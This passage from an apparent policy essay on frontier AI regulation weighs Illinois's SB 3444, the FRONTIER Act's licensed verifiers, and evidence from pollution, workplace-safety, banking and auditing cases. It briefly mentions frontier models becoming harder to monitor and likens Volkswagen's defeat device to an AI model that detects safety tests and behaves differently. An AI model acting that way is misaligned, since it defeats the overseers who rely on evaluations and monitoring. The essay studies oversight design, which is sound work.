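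SB 3444 did include an optional link to outside standards. A developer with a protocol similar to the one the bill described would qualify automatically if it agreed to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements. The bill required only this agreement and did not specify a consequence for then ignoring the code. Illinois would also have given the code more weight than the EU does. A promise to follow it could have blocked a claim by the families of a hundred people who died, whereas in the EU, actually following the code does not conclusively prove compliance even with the AI Act.

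A developer could also qualify by agreeing to give a federal agency access to its models for testing. The agreement had to let the government release information about its evaluations of public models, but the models did not have to pass any test. CSIS reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all have testing agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so some of them might already have met much of this condition.

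OpenAI supported SB 3444. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the company said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. A stronger argument for a safe harbor is that a jury may judge a careful developer harshly after a disaster, as Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment suggests. A developer that has met a demanding standard has a fair claim to protection from that risk, but SB 3444 would have given the protection without requiring such a standard.

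Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

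The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records several extended committee deadlines and no vote on the bill. On May 22, 2026, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, a step that usually ends a bill's chances. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which includes a yearly audit but no such protection from lawsuits.

### Principles first, rules later

Two years earlier, in *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments regulate frontier AI mostly through broad principles at first, such as a requirement that systems be safe and secure, and make the requirements more specific as practice matures. Some requirements could be specific from the start. They also recommended that regulators and independent third parties closely oversee how developers apply the principles in the meantime, and that governments urgently build their own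 expertise.

Schuett and colleagues reason that the risks are not yet well understood, many safety practices are new, and developers are in the best position to invent better ones. They argue that regulators lack the information to write detailed rules but are better able to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. They also assume that developers can cope with some legal uncertainty and that developers' incentives differ from the public's, so they want close oversight. They accept that more detailed rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

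The assumption about regulators is the most doubtful. Criticizing a safety plan is usually easier than writing a good rule for a whole industry, but it still takes access and technical knowledge. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for the most advanced models as small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. Without enough supervisors, developers could end up deciding for themselves what a principle means.

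Europe has come closest to the proposal. It has a general duty in the AI Act, a more detailed code, a plan to replace the code with standards, and a regulator with real powers. The American states have mostly written precise rules, on matters such as deadlines for reporting incidents, without a general duty. They could add rules as practice matures, but these would not cover a serious danger that legislators had missed.

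The events of 2026 give some support to keeping the technical requirements flexible. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. If a 2024 law had required a particular monitoring method, developers might now be using that method to comply even as it became less effective. Incident deadlines and basic protections for model weights are much less likely to go out of date, so legislators can reasonably make them specific now.

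## Whether required procedures change conduct

Schuett and colleagues' proposal works only if a broad duty to manage risks makes companies safer, and doesn't just make them write more documents. Nobody can measure this for AI catastrophes, because none have happened. Researchers have measured it for pollution and workplace injuries, which are common enough to count, and found moderate improvements. In the workplace studies, these came mostly where someone checked more than the paperwork.

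### Factories that had to write a plan

In the late 1980s and the 1990s, 14 American states began to require that factories using toxic chemicals study where their pollution came from and write a plan to reduce it. The factories set their own goals and generally did not have to carry out the plans.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared manufacturing plants in these states with plants in states without such a law, using the emissions that plants must report to a federal inventory. Plants with a planning duty cut their total toxic releases by more. The extra reduction was roughly 30 percent, which is a lot for a law that mainly required planning, but it was no longer detectable more than about six years after a state adopted its law. Plants with a planning duty were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by replacing an ingredient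 instead of treating the waste.

The effect may have faded because firms found the easiest savings when they wrote their first plan and had little left to find in later ones. A frontier developer's risks change with each new model, so its planning might stay useful for longer. The planning might also become routine, with staff reusing last year's assessment for a new model almost unchanged.

The plants reported their own emissions, and a state that passed a planning law may have put other pressure on its factories at the same time. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* partly addresses the second problem by using differences in when states started their programs and a 1990 federal pollution prevention law. It reports strong evidence that such programs can affect toxic releases.

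Planning seems to have had less effect when the industry ran the program itself. Under Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's trade association required its members to assess accident risks, write emergency plans and train employees (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members' environmental performance improved more slowly than that of chemical companies outside the program. The association had no serious penalty for members that ignored its requirements, so a poor performer could join for the sake of its reputation without meeting them.

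### Injury prevention in California

Since 1991, California has required employers to have a written injury prevention program. They must also survey the workplace for hazards and fix them, train workers, and investigate the causes of injuries. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that employers had broken this rule more often than any other state workplace safety standard, and that inspectors cited it in about a quarter of all inspections.

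RAND, a nonprofit research organization, published the first evaluation of the rule in 2012, two decades after it took effect. The rule reduced injuries only at businesses that inspectors had cited for breaking its more specific requirements, according to Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012). Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers* reports that when inspectors found an employer had failed to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate injuries, its injury rate fell by at least 20 percent over the next two years. John Mendeloff, who led the study, called the overall effects "real, but not very large".

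Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an unusually bad year. But both groups of employers had the same duty, and the improvement appeared in the group whose conduct an inspector had examined. Penalties can't explain much of the improvement, because they averaged $125 per violation, according to ISHN's *What's so scary about I2P2?* (2012).

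According to Insurance Journal, Mendeloff suggested that inspectors go beyond the paperwork by asking employers why their programs had not prevented the hazards and injuries the inspectors found. This is an easy way to test a program, and it would work just as well after an AI incident.

*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, a 2026 study, found a similar difference between enrolling in a safety program and carrying it out. Enrolling had only a weak and inconsistent association with injury rates, but firms that completed their action plans had up to 14 percent fewer injuries that kept people off work, excluding COVID-19 cases. Participation was voluntary, so the more careful firms may have been the ones that completed their plans. Some firms may also have become better at handling claims, or kept injured workers on lighter duties so that the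 injury no longer counted as lost time.

A company can also reduce its everyday injuries while a much larger danger grows. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A federal rule already required the refinery to analyze and manage the hazards of its chemical processes. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for evidence that those processes were safe. A frontier developer could similarly mistake a decline in harmful chatbot answers for evidence that its safeguards would stop a determined bioterrorist.

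### How paperwork comes to count as compliance

Paper compliance means having written procedures that do not govern what the company does. A company can use them to deceive a regulator, but the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how paper compliance can arise without anyone lying. She studied the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without defining it, and tried to explain why so much inequality remained 50 years later.

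*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman 2020) summarizes Edelman's account of how companies respond to discrimination law. Because the law is vague, a company's lawyers and personnel managers have to decide what it requires. Their job is to protect the company, so they tend to treat the law as a risk of being sued. They write policies, run training, appoint diversity officers and set up complaint procedures, which other companies copy. An employee who suffers discrimination then takes her complaint to the company's own staff, who decide what the law means in her case. If she later sues, the employer shows the judge its policies and procedures, and the judge may accept them as evidence that it did not discriminate. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity" because the companies the law is supposed to control end up determining what it requires.

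Some of these procedures do good, and a written policy can be a first step toward changing how a company behaves. But a company can also have a policy it never enforces, a diversity officer with no power, or a review board that rejects every complaint, and to a court these can look much like effective procedures.

The Supreme Court made procedures more valuable to employers in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998). It gave employers a defense to some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. On a careful reading, this defense does not protect an employer whose procedures are a sham. In an earlier case, the court had rejected the idea that merely having a grievance procedure was enough. The problem is therefore more in how judges apply the test than in the test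 itself.

*When Organizations Rule* tested Edelman's theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly inferred from the presence of procedures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little clout and when the legal theory required them to rule on a feature of the organization they could not observe. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such procedures without examining them. This finding may overstate the procedures' effect, because a judge who already meant to rule for the employer could have mentioned its policy as one more reason.

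The finding about things judges cannot observe is bad news for AI law, because a judge can see a developer's 60-page framework, its safety committee and a certificate from an outside evaluator, but not whether its safeguards would stop an attack that nobody has tried.

Many areas of American law reduce a company's liability if it can show that it had an "effective" compliance program. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) found little evidence that such programs reduce misconduct and argued that they may largely be window dressing. She focused on the incentive these laws create. If a $100,000 training course earns a company the same legal protection as a $10 million change to its product, the company has a reason to choose the course. Bennear's and RAND's later studies are evidence that required procedures can work, but they concern duties that government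 imposed directly. Krawiec criticized laws that give companies credit for programs when something has gone wrong, so her argument applies most strongly to safe harbors such as the one in Illinois's SB 3444.

Waldman argues that privacy law is going the same way. He interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives at companies that sell compliance software, and found that training, audits and paper trails were replacing protection for consumers. Specific requirements did not always help, because where a law clearly required a record or an assessment, a company could buy software to generate it. He also found many privacy officers working hard to protect people, and he thinks lawmakers can still reverse the trend. Interviews are good evidence of how the substitution happens, but they can't establish how common it is.

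*Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* compares documents with conduct more directly. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement that many companies had used to send personal data to the United States. The study examined how more than 2,500 apps in the Spanish Google Play store responded, and found discrepancies between their privacy policies and where they sent data. Research that relies on companies' own reports may therefore underestimate how often they break the law.

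Courts and regulators can look beyond an organization's documents to its conduct. In the Bulgarian tax agency case, the Court of Justice told judges to examine how security measures worked in practice. The ICO did so when it compared Capita's response to an alarm with the company's own target.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

American banks must have an anti-money-laundering program reasonably designed to secure compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main federal law on the subject. The program must include internal controls, independent testing, staff training and an officer in charge. TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the country, had elements of a program that "appeared adequate on paper", according to the Justice Department announcement *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (IRS, 2024).

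The central control in such a program is software that searches transactions for suspicious patterns. From January 1, 2018, to April 12, 2024, TD deliberately left out most checks, all domestic transfers through the network that banks use for payroll and bills, and many other kinds of transaction. As a result, 92 percent of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. The bank added no new search patterns from at least 2014 until late 2022, and it introduced the payment service Zelle without making sure that its monitoring covered those payments.

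For about a decade, federal regulators and TD's own internal auditors repeatedly warned its managers about the monitoring. Meanwhile, senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets could not grow from year to year even as profits and risks did. The bank postponed or canceled improvements to save money. Employees wrote to each other that the bank was an "easy target".

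Criminals also noticed, and between 2019 and 2023 three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD accounts. One network deposited large amounts of cash and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep the transactions going. In another scheme, five employees issued dozens of ATM cards to launderers, who used them to withdraw money in Colombia.

On October 10, 2024, TD pleaded guilty to conspiring to fail to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering program, to fail to file accurate reports of cash transactions, and to launder money. It agreed to pay almost $1.9 billion to resolve the criminal case, and regulators' penalties brought the total to about $3.1 billion, according to Fortune's *Feds slap TD Bank with $3.1 billion in fines for money laundering* (2024). The plea agreement requires an independent monitor for three years. Regulators also capped the assets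 of TD's US banks at $434 billion, according to Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024). The cap may have hurt TD more than the fine, since prosecutors said the bank had put growth ahead of its legal duties.

The TD case is good evidence that a duty to have a reasonably designed program can support a severe penalty. It was clear without expert help that monitoring 8 percent of transactions was inadequate. The case is less informative about a bank that makes an honest but poor attempt, because TD's managers knew of the gaps and chose to keep them.

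The TD case also reflects poorly on supervision. The law required independent testing, and TD's auditors did report the problem, but their reports changed very little. Regulators had found weaknesses years before the networks arrived, yet TD could keep treating its program as a cost to hold down. Bank examiners have a legal right to see internal records and visit banks regularly, so lack of access doesn't explain the failure. Somebody with authority needed to make ignoring the findings more expensive for TD than fixing the software.

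### How little the law asks of directors

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has one of the weakest process duties. Its courts require directors to monitor whether their company is obeying the law. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 decision. Shareholders enforce it by suing the directors on the company's behalf, so any money recovered normally goes to the company and not to people it has injured.

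To hold directors liable for failed oversight, shareholders must prove bad faith. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), they can do so by showing that the directors completely failed to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Directors must make a good-faith effort (the court's word was "try") to set up and monitor such a system, but they have wide discretion over its design.

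Most *Caremark* claims fail because the board had some oversight system. A committee responsible for the risk is usually enough, and so are regular reports from management or the use of outside auditors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a bank had paid $50 million over failures under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that TD later broke. The claim against its directors failed because the board had set up numerous procedures and received periodic reports. General Motors shareholders also lost a case involving the deaths of customers, because GM had a system for reporting risks to the board and the shareholders argued only that it should have been better. Courts applying *Caremark* therefore barely examine whether a system is adequate.

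*Marchand* was unusual because the board appeared to have no system at all. It concerned Blue Bell, a Texas company that makes little except ice cream. According to the complaint, which the court had to accept as true at that stage, Blue Bell had five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten in 2014. Management knew, but the board minutes from those years do not mention listeria. On February 13, 2015, Texas health officials told the company of positive tests in its products. The board met six days later and again did not discuss listeria. The first recall began four days after that meeting, and three people died in the outbreak.

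A lower court had dismissed the claim, reasoning that the shareholder was complaining about how well Blue Bell's controls worked. The company had safety manuals, an outside laboratory and regular government inspections. The Supreme Court reversed in June 2019, holding that these measures showed only that management was nominally following certain standard requirements. The board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it. Because the company's survival depended on safe ice cream, the court found these omissions enough to infer bad faith and let the case continue.

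Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery let the claim proceed because the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety and had treated the first crash as a public relations problem instead of a red flag. The directors then settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing’s Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

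These cases give the directors of a frontier developer a good reason to put safety on the agenda. But a board that appointed a safety committee, received quarterly reports and asked a few questions would probably satisfy *Caremark*, even if the safeguards in the reports were poor. The standard is low for sensible reasons. Individual directors may have to pay for the company's losses, and a judge looking back after a disaster could easily be too hard on them. Those reasons apply much less strongly to a duty on the company itself, so legislators should not borrow the good-faith test for an AI law.

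### Northern Rock and the British regulator

Before the financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) promoted "principles-based" regulation. The FSA still had a long rulebook but put more weight on 11 general principles. One of them required a firm to take reasonable care to organize and control its affairs responsibly, with adequate risk management systems. The FSA expected a firm's managers to work out what this meant for their business.

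Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets. About 18 months before those markets stopped lending, an FSA panel decided that the bank needed only the lightest supervision and lengthened the time between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*. In September 2007 the bank needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and depositors lined up to withdraw their savings. The government guaranteed the deposits and took over the bank early in 2008.

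In March 2008 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) published a summary of its internal auditors' review of how it had supervised Northern Rock. The auditors found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's management hard enough about the weakness of its business model as markets changed. Too few people were supervising the bank, their managers did not check their work adequately, and the FSA had not used its information properly. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reports that key meetings also went unrecorded. The auditors thought the general framework was sound and the main problem was how the FSA had applied it. The FSA's board reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation.

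An agency has an obvious interest in concluding that its philosophy was right and its staff were too few. But a committee of Parliament had also found that the FSA did not devote enough resources or time to Northern Rock, according to Central Banking's *Lessons of Northern Rock*. As early as 2004, the FSA, the Treasury and the Bank of England had identified gaps in their ability to deal with a failing bank, but they did not make closing them a priority, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*.

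The FSA's board added that better supervision might not have saved the bank. That is possible, since very few people expected the markets to freeze so completely. But the bank was known to depend on those markets, and supervisors could have asked what it would do if they closed. A year later, after much larger banks had failed, the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, was less confident in regulating by principles, and said it does not work with people who have no principles.

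### Blaming the standard or the enforcement

One way to tell a bad standard from bad enforcement is to ask whether a competent, well-staffed regulator could have used the same wording to require the company to change before the harm occurred. If so, the wording was probably good enough.

| Case | Could the duty have reached the problem? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| California injury programs | Yes, because employers had to find and fix hazards | Enforcement: too much attention to documents and tiny fines |
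| Harassment procedures | Yes, because the defense requires reasonable care | Judges who did not examine whether the procedures worked |
| TD Bank | Yes, because the program had to be reasonably designed | Enforcement: years of warnings with too little consequence |
| *Caremark* claims | Usually not, if the board had any real system | The standard, which requires only good faith |
| Northern Rock | Probably, because risk management had to be adequate | Supervision, though better supervision might not have been enough |

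On this test, the standard clearly failed only in *Caremark*. But the others may look better in this comparison than they should. If governments reliably fail to provide the skilled supervisors that a broad duty needs, a legislator should count that against the duty. An inspector with ten workplaces to visit this week will naturally look for the document, because its absence is easy to prove.

Defenders of broad duties reply that companies also get around fixed rules. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, yet TD's employees processed far larger deposits without identifying the people making them. Northern Rock met its numerical capital requirements but still ran out of cash, because those requirements measured its ability to absorb losses, not to keep borrowing. Volkswagen faced exact limits on nitrogen oxide emissions, but it programmed its diesel cars to turn the pollution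 controls fully on only when they detected an official test. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the limit.

Volkswagen's trick closely resembles the problem of an AI model that recognizes a safety test and behaves differently. A developer that had to pass one fixed test would have a reason to train for that test, whereas a general duty would also oblige it to find out whether the result held outside the laboratory. But the fixed limit was useful once independent researchers measured the cars on the road, because Volkswagen could not argue that emissions 40 times the limit met any reasonable interpretation of it. This is another reason to combine a general duty with a few exact requirements, as the Safeguards Rule does, since even an inspector with little time can prove that a company broke an exact requirement.

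Neither would have much effect without inspection. Knight Capital broke fairly specific requirements for more than a year before anyone outside the firm noticed, and Volkswagen sold diesel cars rigged to cheat emissions tests in the United States for about six years before regulators publicly accused it.

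## Who checks adequacy and what happens when a developer falls short

Independent researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by testing ordinary cars on the road. Outsiders can't do the same for a frontier developer's unreleased model. They can't rerun the company's tests, read what its staff wrote about the results, or count the people who can copy the weights. A duty of reasonable care can in principle require better safeguards before any harm occurs, but only if someone independent sees the evidence in time to act on it.

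### Examiners, auditors, attorneys general and plaintiffs

| | Access before harm | Expertise | Incentives | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government examiners | Continuous, if the law grants it | Hard to recruit at government salaries | No fees from the developer, but exposed to politics and to job offers from industry | Quick to notice a problem, sometimes slow to get it fixed |
| Private auditors the developer pays | Whatever the law or the contract grants | Can pay more and specialize | Want the developer to hire them again | Quick to report, but cannot compel anything |
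| State attorneys general | Mostly after something raises suspicion | Hire experts for each case | Independent of the developer, but drawn to visible harms | Months or years |
| Injured people who sue | None until after the harm | Each side hires its own experts | Strong reason to find fault | Usually years |

Private lawsuits come too late to check adequacy before harm occurs, because a negligence claim requires an injury. Europe's rule that a company must prove its security was appropriate would help a victim win her case but not find the weakness beforehand. State attorneys general can sue earlier, but they usually need a reason to suspect a violation, and few could afford a team of AI engineers to watch half a dozen companies.

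That leaves government examiners and private auditors as the realistic candidates to check safeguards in advance. An examiner doesn't depend on the company for future work, but TD Bank's case shows that examiners can report a problem for years without getting it fixed. An auditing firm can hire faster and pay better than a government agency, but the company it judges usually chooses and pays it.

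### Auditors and the companies that pay them

American public companies hire the firms that audit their accounts. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect those firms' work. Its inspectors found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The board picks many of the riskier audits, so these rates overstate how bad the average audit is, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. Still, these deficiencies occurred in a mature profession with detailed standards, licenses and a dedicated inspector, none of which AI auditing has yet.

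Better evidence on payment comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants, and they randomly chose about half to have their audits under new rules:

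- the researchers assigned an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- other technical staff returned to some plants, without warning the auditor, and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in smoke. The repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain as incompetence. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

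The trial tested all the changes as a package, so we can't tell whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements accounted for most of the effect. The repeat measurements would also be harder to copy for AI, because two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards would stop a bioterrorist, whereas two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. Other parts of an AI audit are closer to a chimney reading, since a second team can rerun a capability test, try the same attacks on a safeguard, or check who has access to the weights.

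### Three tiers of developer

The FRONTIER Act would require the biggest companies to get private verification of adequacy. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
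| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; register; commission a yearly audit of whether it followed the framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed organization to assess whether its framework and safeguards are adequate |

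A company must meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to be in the upper tiers. One that had spent $20 billion on its models but earned only $40 million would be in the lowest tier and would not need a framework, however dangerous its models were. This case is plausible, since several well-funded startups have sold very little while they did research. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

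For the middle tier, the yearly audit covers only compliance, as in Illinois. The bill might address adequacy for these companies through a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue "minimum requirements" for frameworks and would then review them every year. The Under Secretary could, for example, require developers to test a model's knowledge of weapons with its refusals switched off, to show what it can do if a user gets around them.

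Her power to punish a developer for ignoring those requirements is less clear. The penalty covers violations of section 4, which has its own list of what a framework must include and doesn't refer to the regulations. A court would probably read the two sections together, because the minimum requirements would be pointless if developers didn't have to meet them. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words to section 4.

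### Licensed verifiers

Only the top tier needs an independent verification organization, or verifier. To get a license, a verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its tests, metrics and methods. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the verifier assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This is the benefit test, which a very useful model could pass while leaving out a worthwhile safeguard. Expert panels would advise the Under Secretary on licenses.

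A verifier would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and its work would cover models that the developer uses only internally. This is far better access than any outsider has under the state laws. The verifier would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate over a draft that the government hadn't seen.

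In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records that companies make at the time of their decisions. The point about records is a good one, because the bill makes developers keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years but doesn't expressly require them to write down why they released a model when they did. A verifier who arrives four months later may have to rely on people's memories or on an explanation written for the verifier.

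The bill leaves most of the details of verifier independence to regulation, directing the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and verifiers' sources of funding. But each developer picks its own verifier, and the bill has no central fund, no random assignment, and no limit on how much of a verifier's income can come from one client. Because there are only a handful of very large developers, losing one as a client could put a verifier out of business.

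Two provisions have the opposite effect. The Under Secretary can order a further assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. If she did this often and unpredictably, it would work much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. She must also revoke a verifier's license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier would therefore have a reason to report weaknesses even when its client objects.

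The system could also take a long time to start. The duty to retain a verifier begins a year after the government first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and issued a license the next day, the first report on adequacy might arrive about two years after the bill became law. If nobody qualified for a license, the duty would never begin. The bill's sponsors seem aware of the risk, because they included a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office on whether a market for verifiers is developing.

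### The timetable for corrective action

When a verifier finds a weakness, its report must recommend corrective actions. A schedule then begins:

- within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer describes to the verifier what it has done or intends to do;
- within 7 more days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate;
- within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

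If new information undermines an earlier report, the verifier must issue a supplemental one within a week, and the developer has 21 days to send the government its response and the verifier's opinion. If inadequate safeguards create an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

These deadlines are short and clear, and a prosecutor could easily prove that a developer missed one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That is over a fifth of average annual revenue for a developer that barely qualifies for the top tier. A California court can impose at most $1 million in total for one violation.

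### Whether inadequate safeguards break the law

Under the bill's current text, failing to reach acceptable mitigation is not itself a violation. Section 5(p) penalizes a developer that fails to retain a verifier, give it access, respond to its findings, obtain an extra assessment when the government orders one, or publish the results. It also penalizes material misrepresentations in the developer's response. Neither this section nor any other provision requires the developer to have adequate safeguards or carry out the corrective actions.

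Suppose a verifier reports that a developer's filters for dangerous biology questions fail too often and recommends a second layer of checks. The developer replies on time that it intends to study the idea for a year. The verifier calls this inadequate, and the developer forwards that opinion to the government and publishes the summary. The developer owes nothing because it met every deadline, but it could have owed $1 million if it had sent the same reply a day late.

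A government lawyer could argue against this reading. Section 5 refers in passing to "corrective action obligations", which suggests that its drafters thought they had created some. The attorney general can seek an injunction to ensure compliance with the whole section, not only the parts on the penalty list. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But an injunction can only enforce a duty that already exists, and the rulemaking requirement is in a list about licensing and overseeing verifiers, so it may refer to corrective action by verifiers. Elsewhere the bill describes the verifier's proposals as actions it "recommended", which is a weak word for an obligation.

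The penalty clause is also carelessly drafted in smaller ways, so the omission could be a mistake. It lists the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, although that subsection imposes no duty on developers. It leaves out the next subsection, which requires developers to keep records, and another that gives the government access to unredacted reports.

The Under Secretary might be able to close the gap herself. If her minimum requirements made every framework include a promise to carry out a verifier's corrective actions, a developer that ignored the verifier would break its own framework and face the same daily penalty under section 4. This would be a roundabout way to create the bill's most important duty, and developers would have good grounds to argue that Congress had not authorized it.

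Congress could instead require the developer to maintain acceptable mitigation and to carry out each corrective action by a stated date unless the government agrees to an alternative. The verifier's list would be more specific than the FTC's order against LabMD, since a judge could see whether the developer had added the second layer of checks. But the government should formally adopt the list before it becomes binding. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal companies set binding terms for others, and a developer could object on similar grounds to taking orders from a private firm.

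Even without a penalty, a finding of inadequacy would matter because it would be a written warning from a government-licensed expert. If the harm later occurred, a plaintiff could use the finding to show the jury which safeguard the developer had declined to add. Publishing the finding might also worry customers and insurers, although the developer can redact trade secrets and details of its safeguards.

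### Emergency orders

The bill gives its strongest power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without going to court. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent to allow it.

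A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can ask for a hearing inside the department. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it if she makes a new finding on the current facts. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs.

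The scope of this power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of a sufficiently large disaster. Under a literal reading, a model with poor safeguards presents such a risk every day that people use it, even if a disaster is unlikely that year, so the Secretary could use an emergency order against ordinary inadequacy. A judge would more likely require some sign that the danger was close, because otherwise the word "imminent" would be redundant. In that case, neither penalties nor emergency orders would apply to chronic but undramatic weaknesses.

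Developers have reason to worry about the lack of early court review. Except for constitutional claims, no court could examine a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A mistaken or politically motivated order could therefore keep a model off the market for more than six weeks, a long time when competitors release new models every month or two. But the bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its August 2026 blueprint for a federal law, asserts that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". A written finding and a deadline would be an improvement on that for the companies too.

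### Immunity, lawsuits and state law

The bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. It would allow suits only for death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct", a term borrowed from the federal law that protects vaccine makers in a public health emergency. The term roughly means intentional wrongdoing in disregard of an obvious and serious danger. The plaintiff would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and could not obtain the verifier's documents until the court had ruled on any early motion to dismiss. A verifier that followed its legal obligations could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. Someone who lost only property could not sue, even if the verifier had been dishonest.

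Verifiers have a reasonable case for some protection from liability. A firm that earned a few million dollars from an assessment could face claims for billions, and insurers might refuse to cover it, so no sensible firm would take the job. But the bill protects verifiers much more than this argument requires. A cap on damages would also keep them in business, while still making them liable for sloppy work. Under the bill, the main penalty for negligence is the loss of a license, which can happen only if the government notices the negligence.

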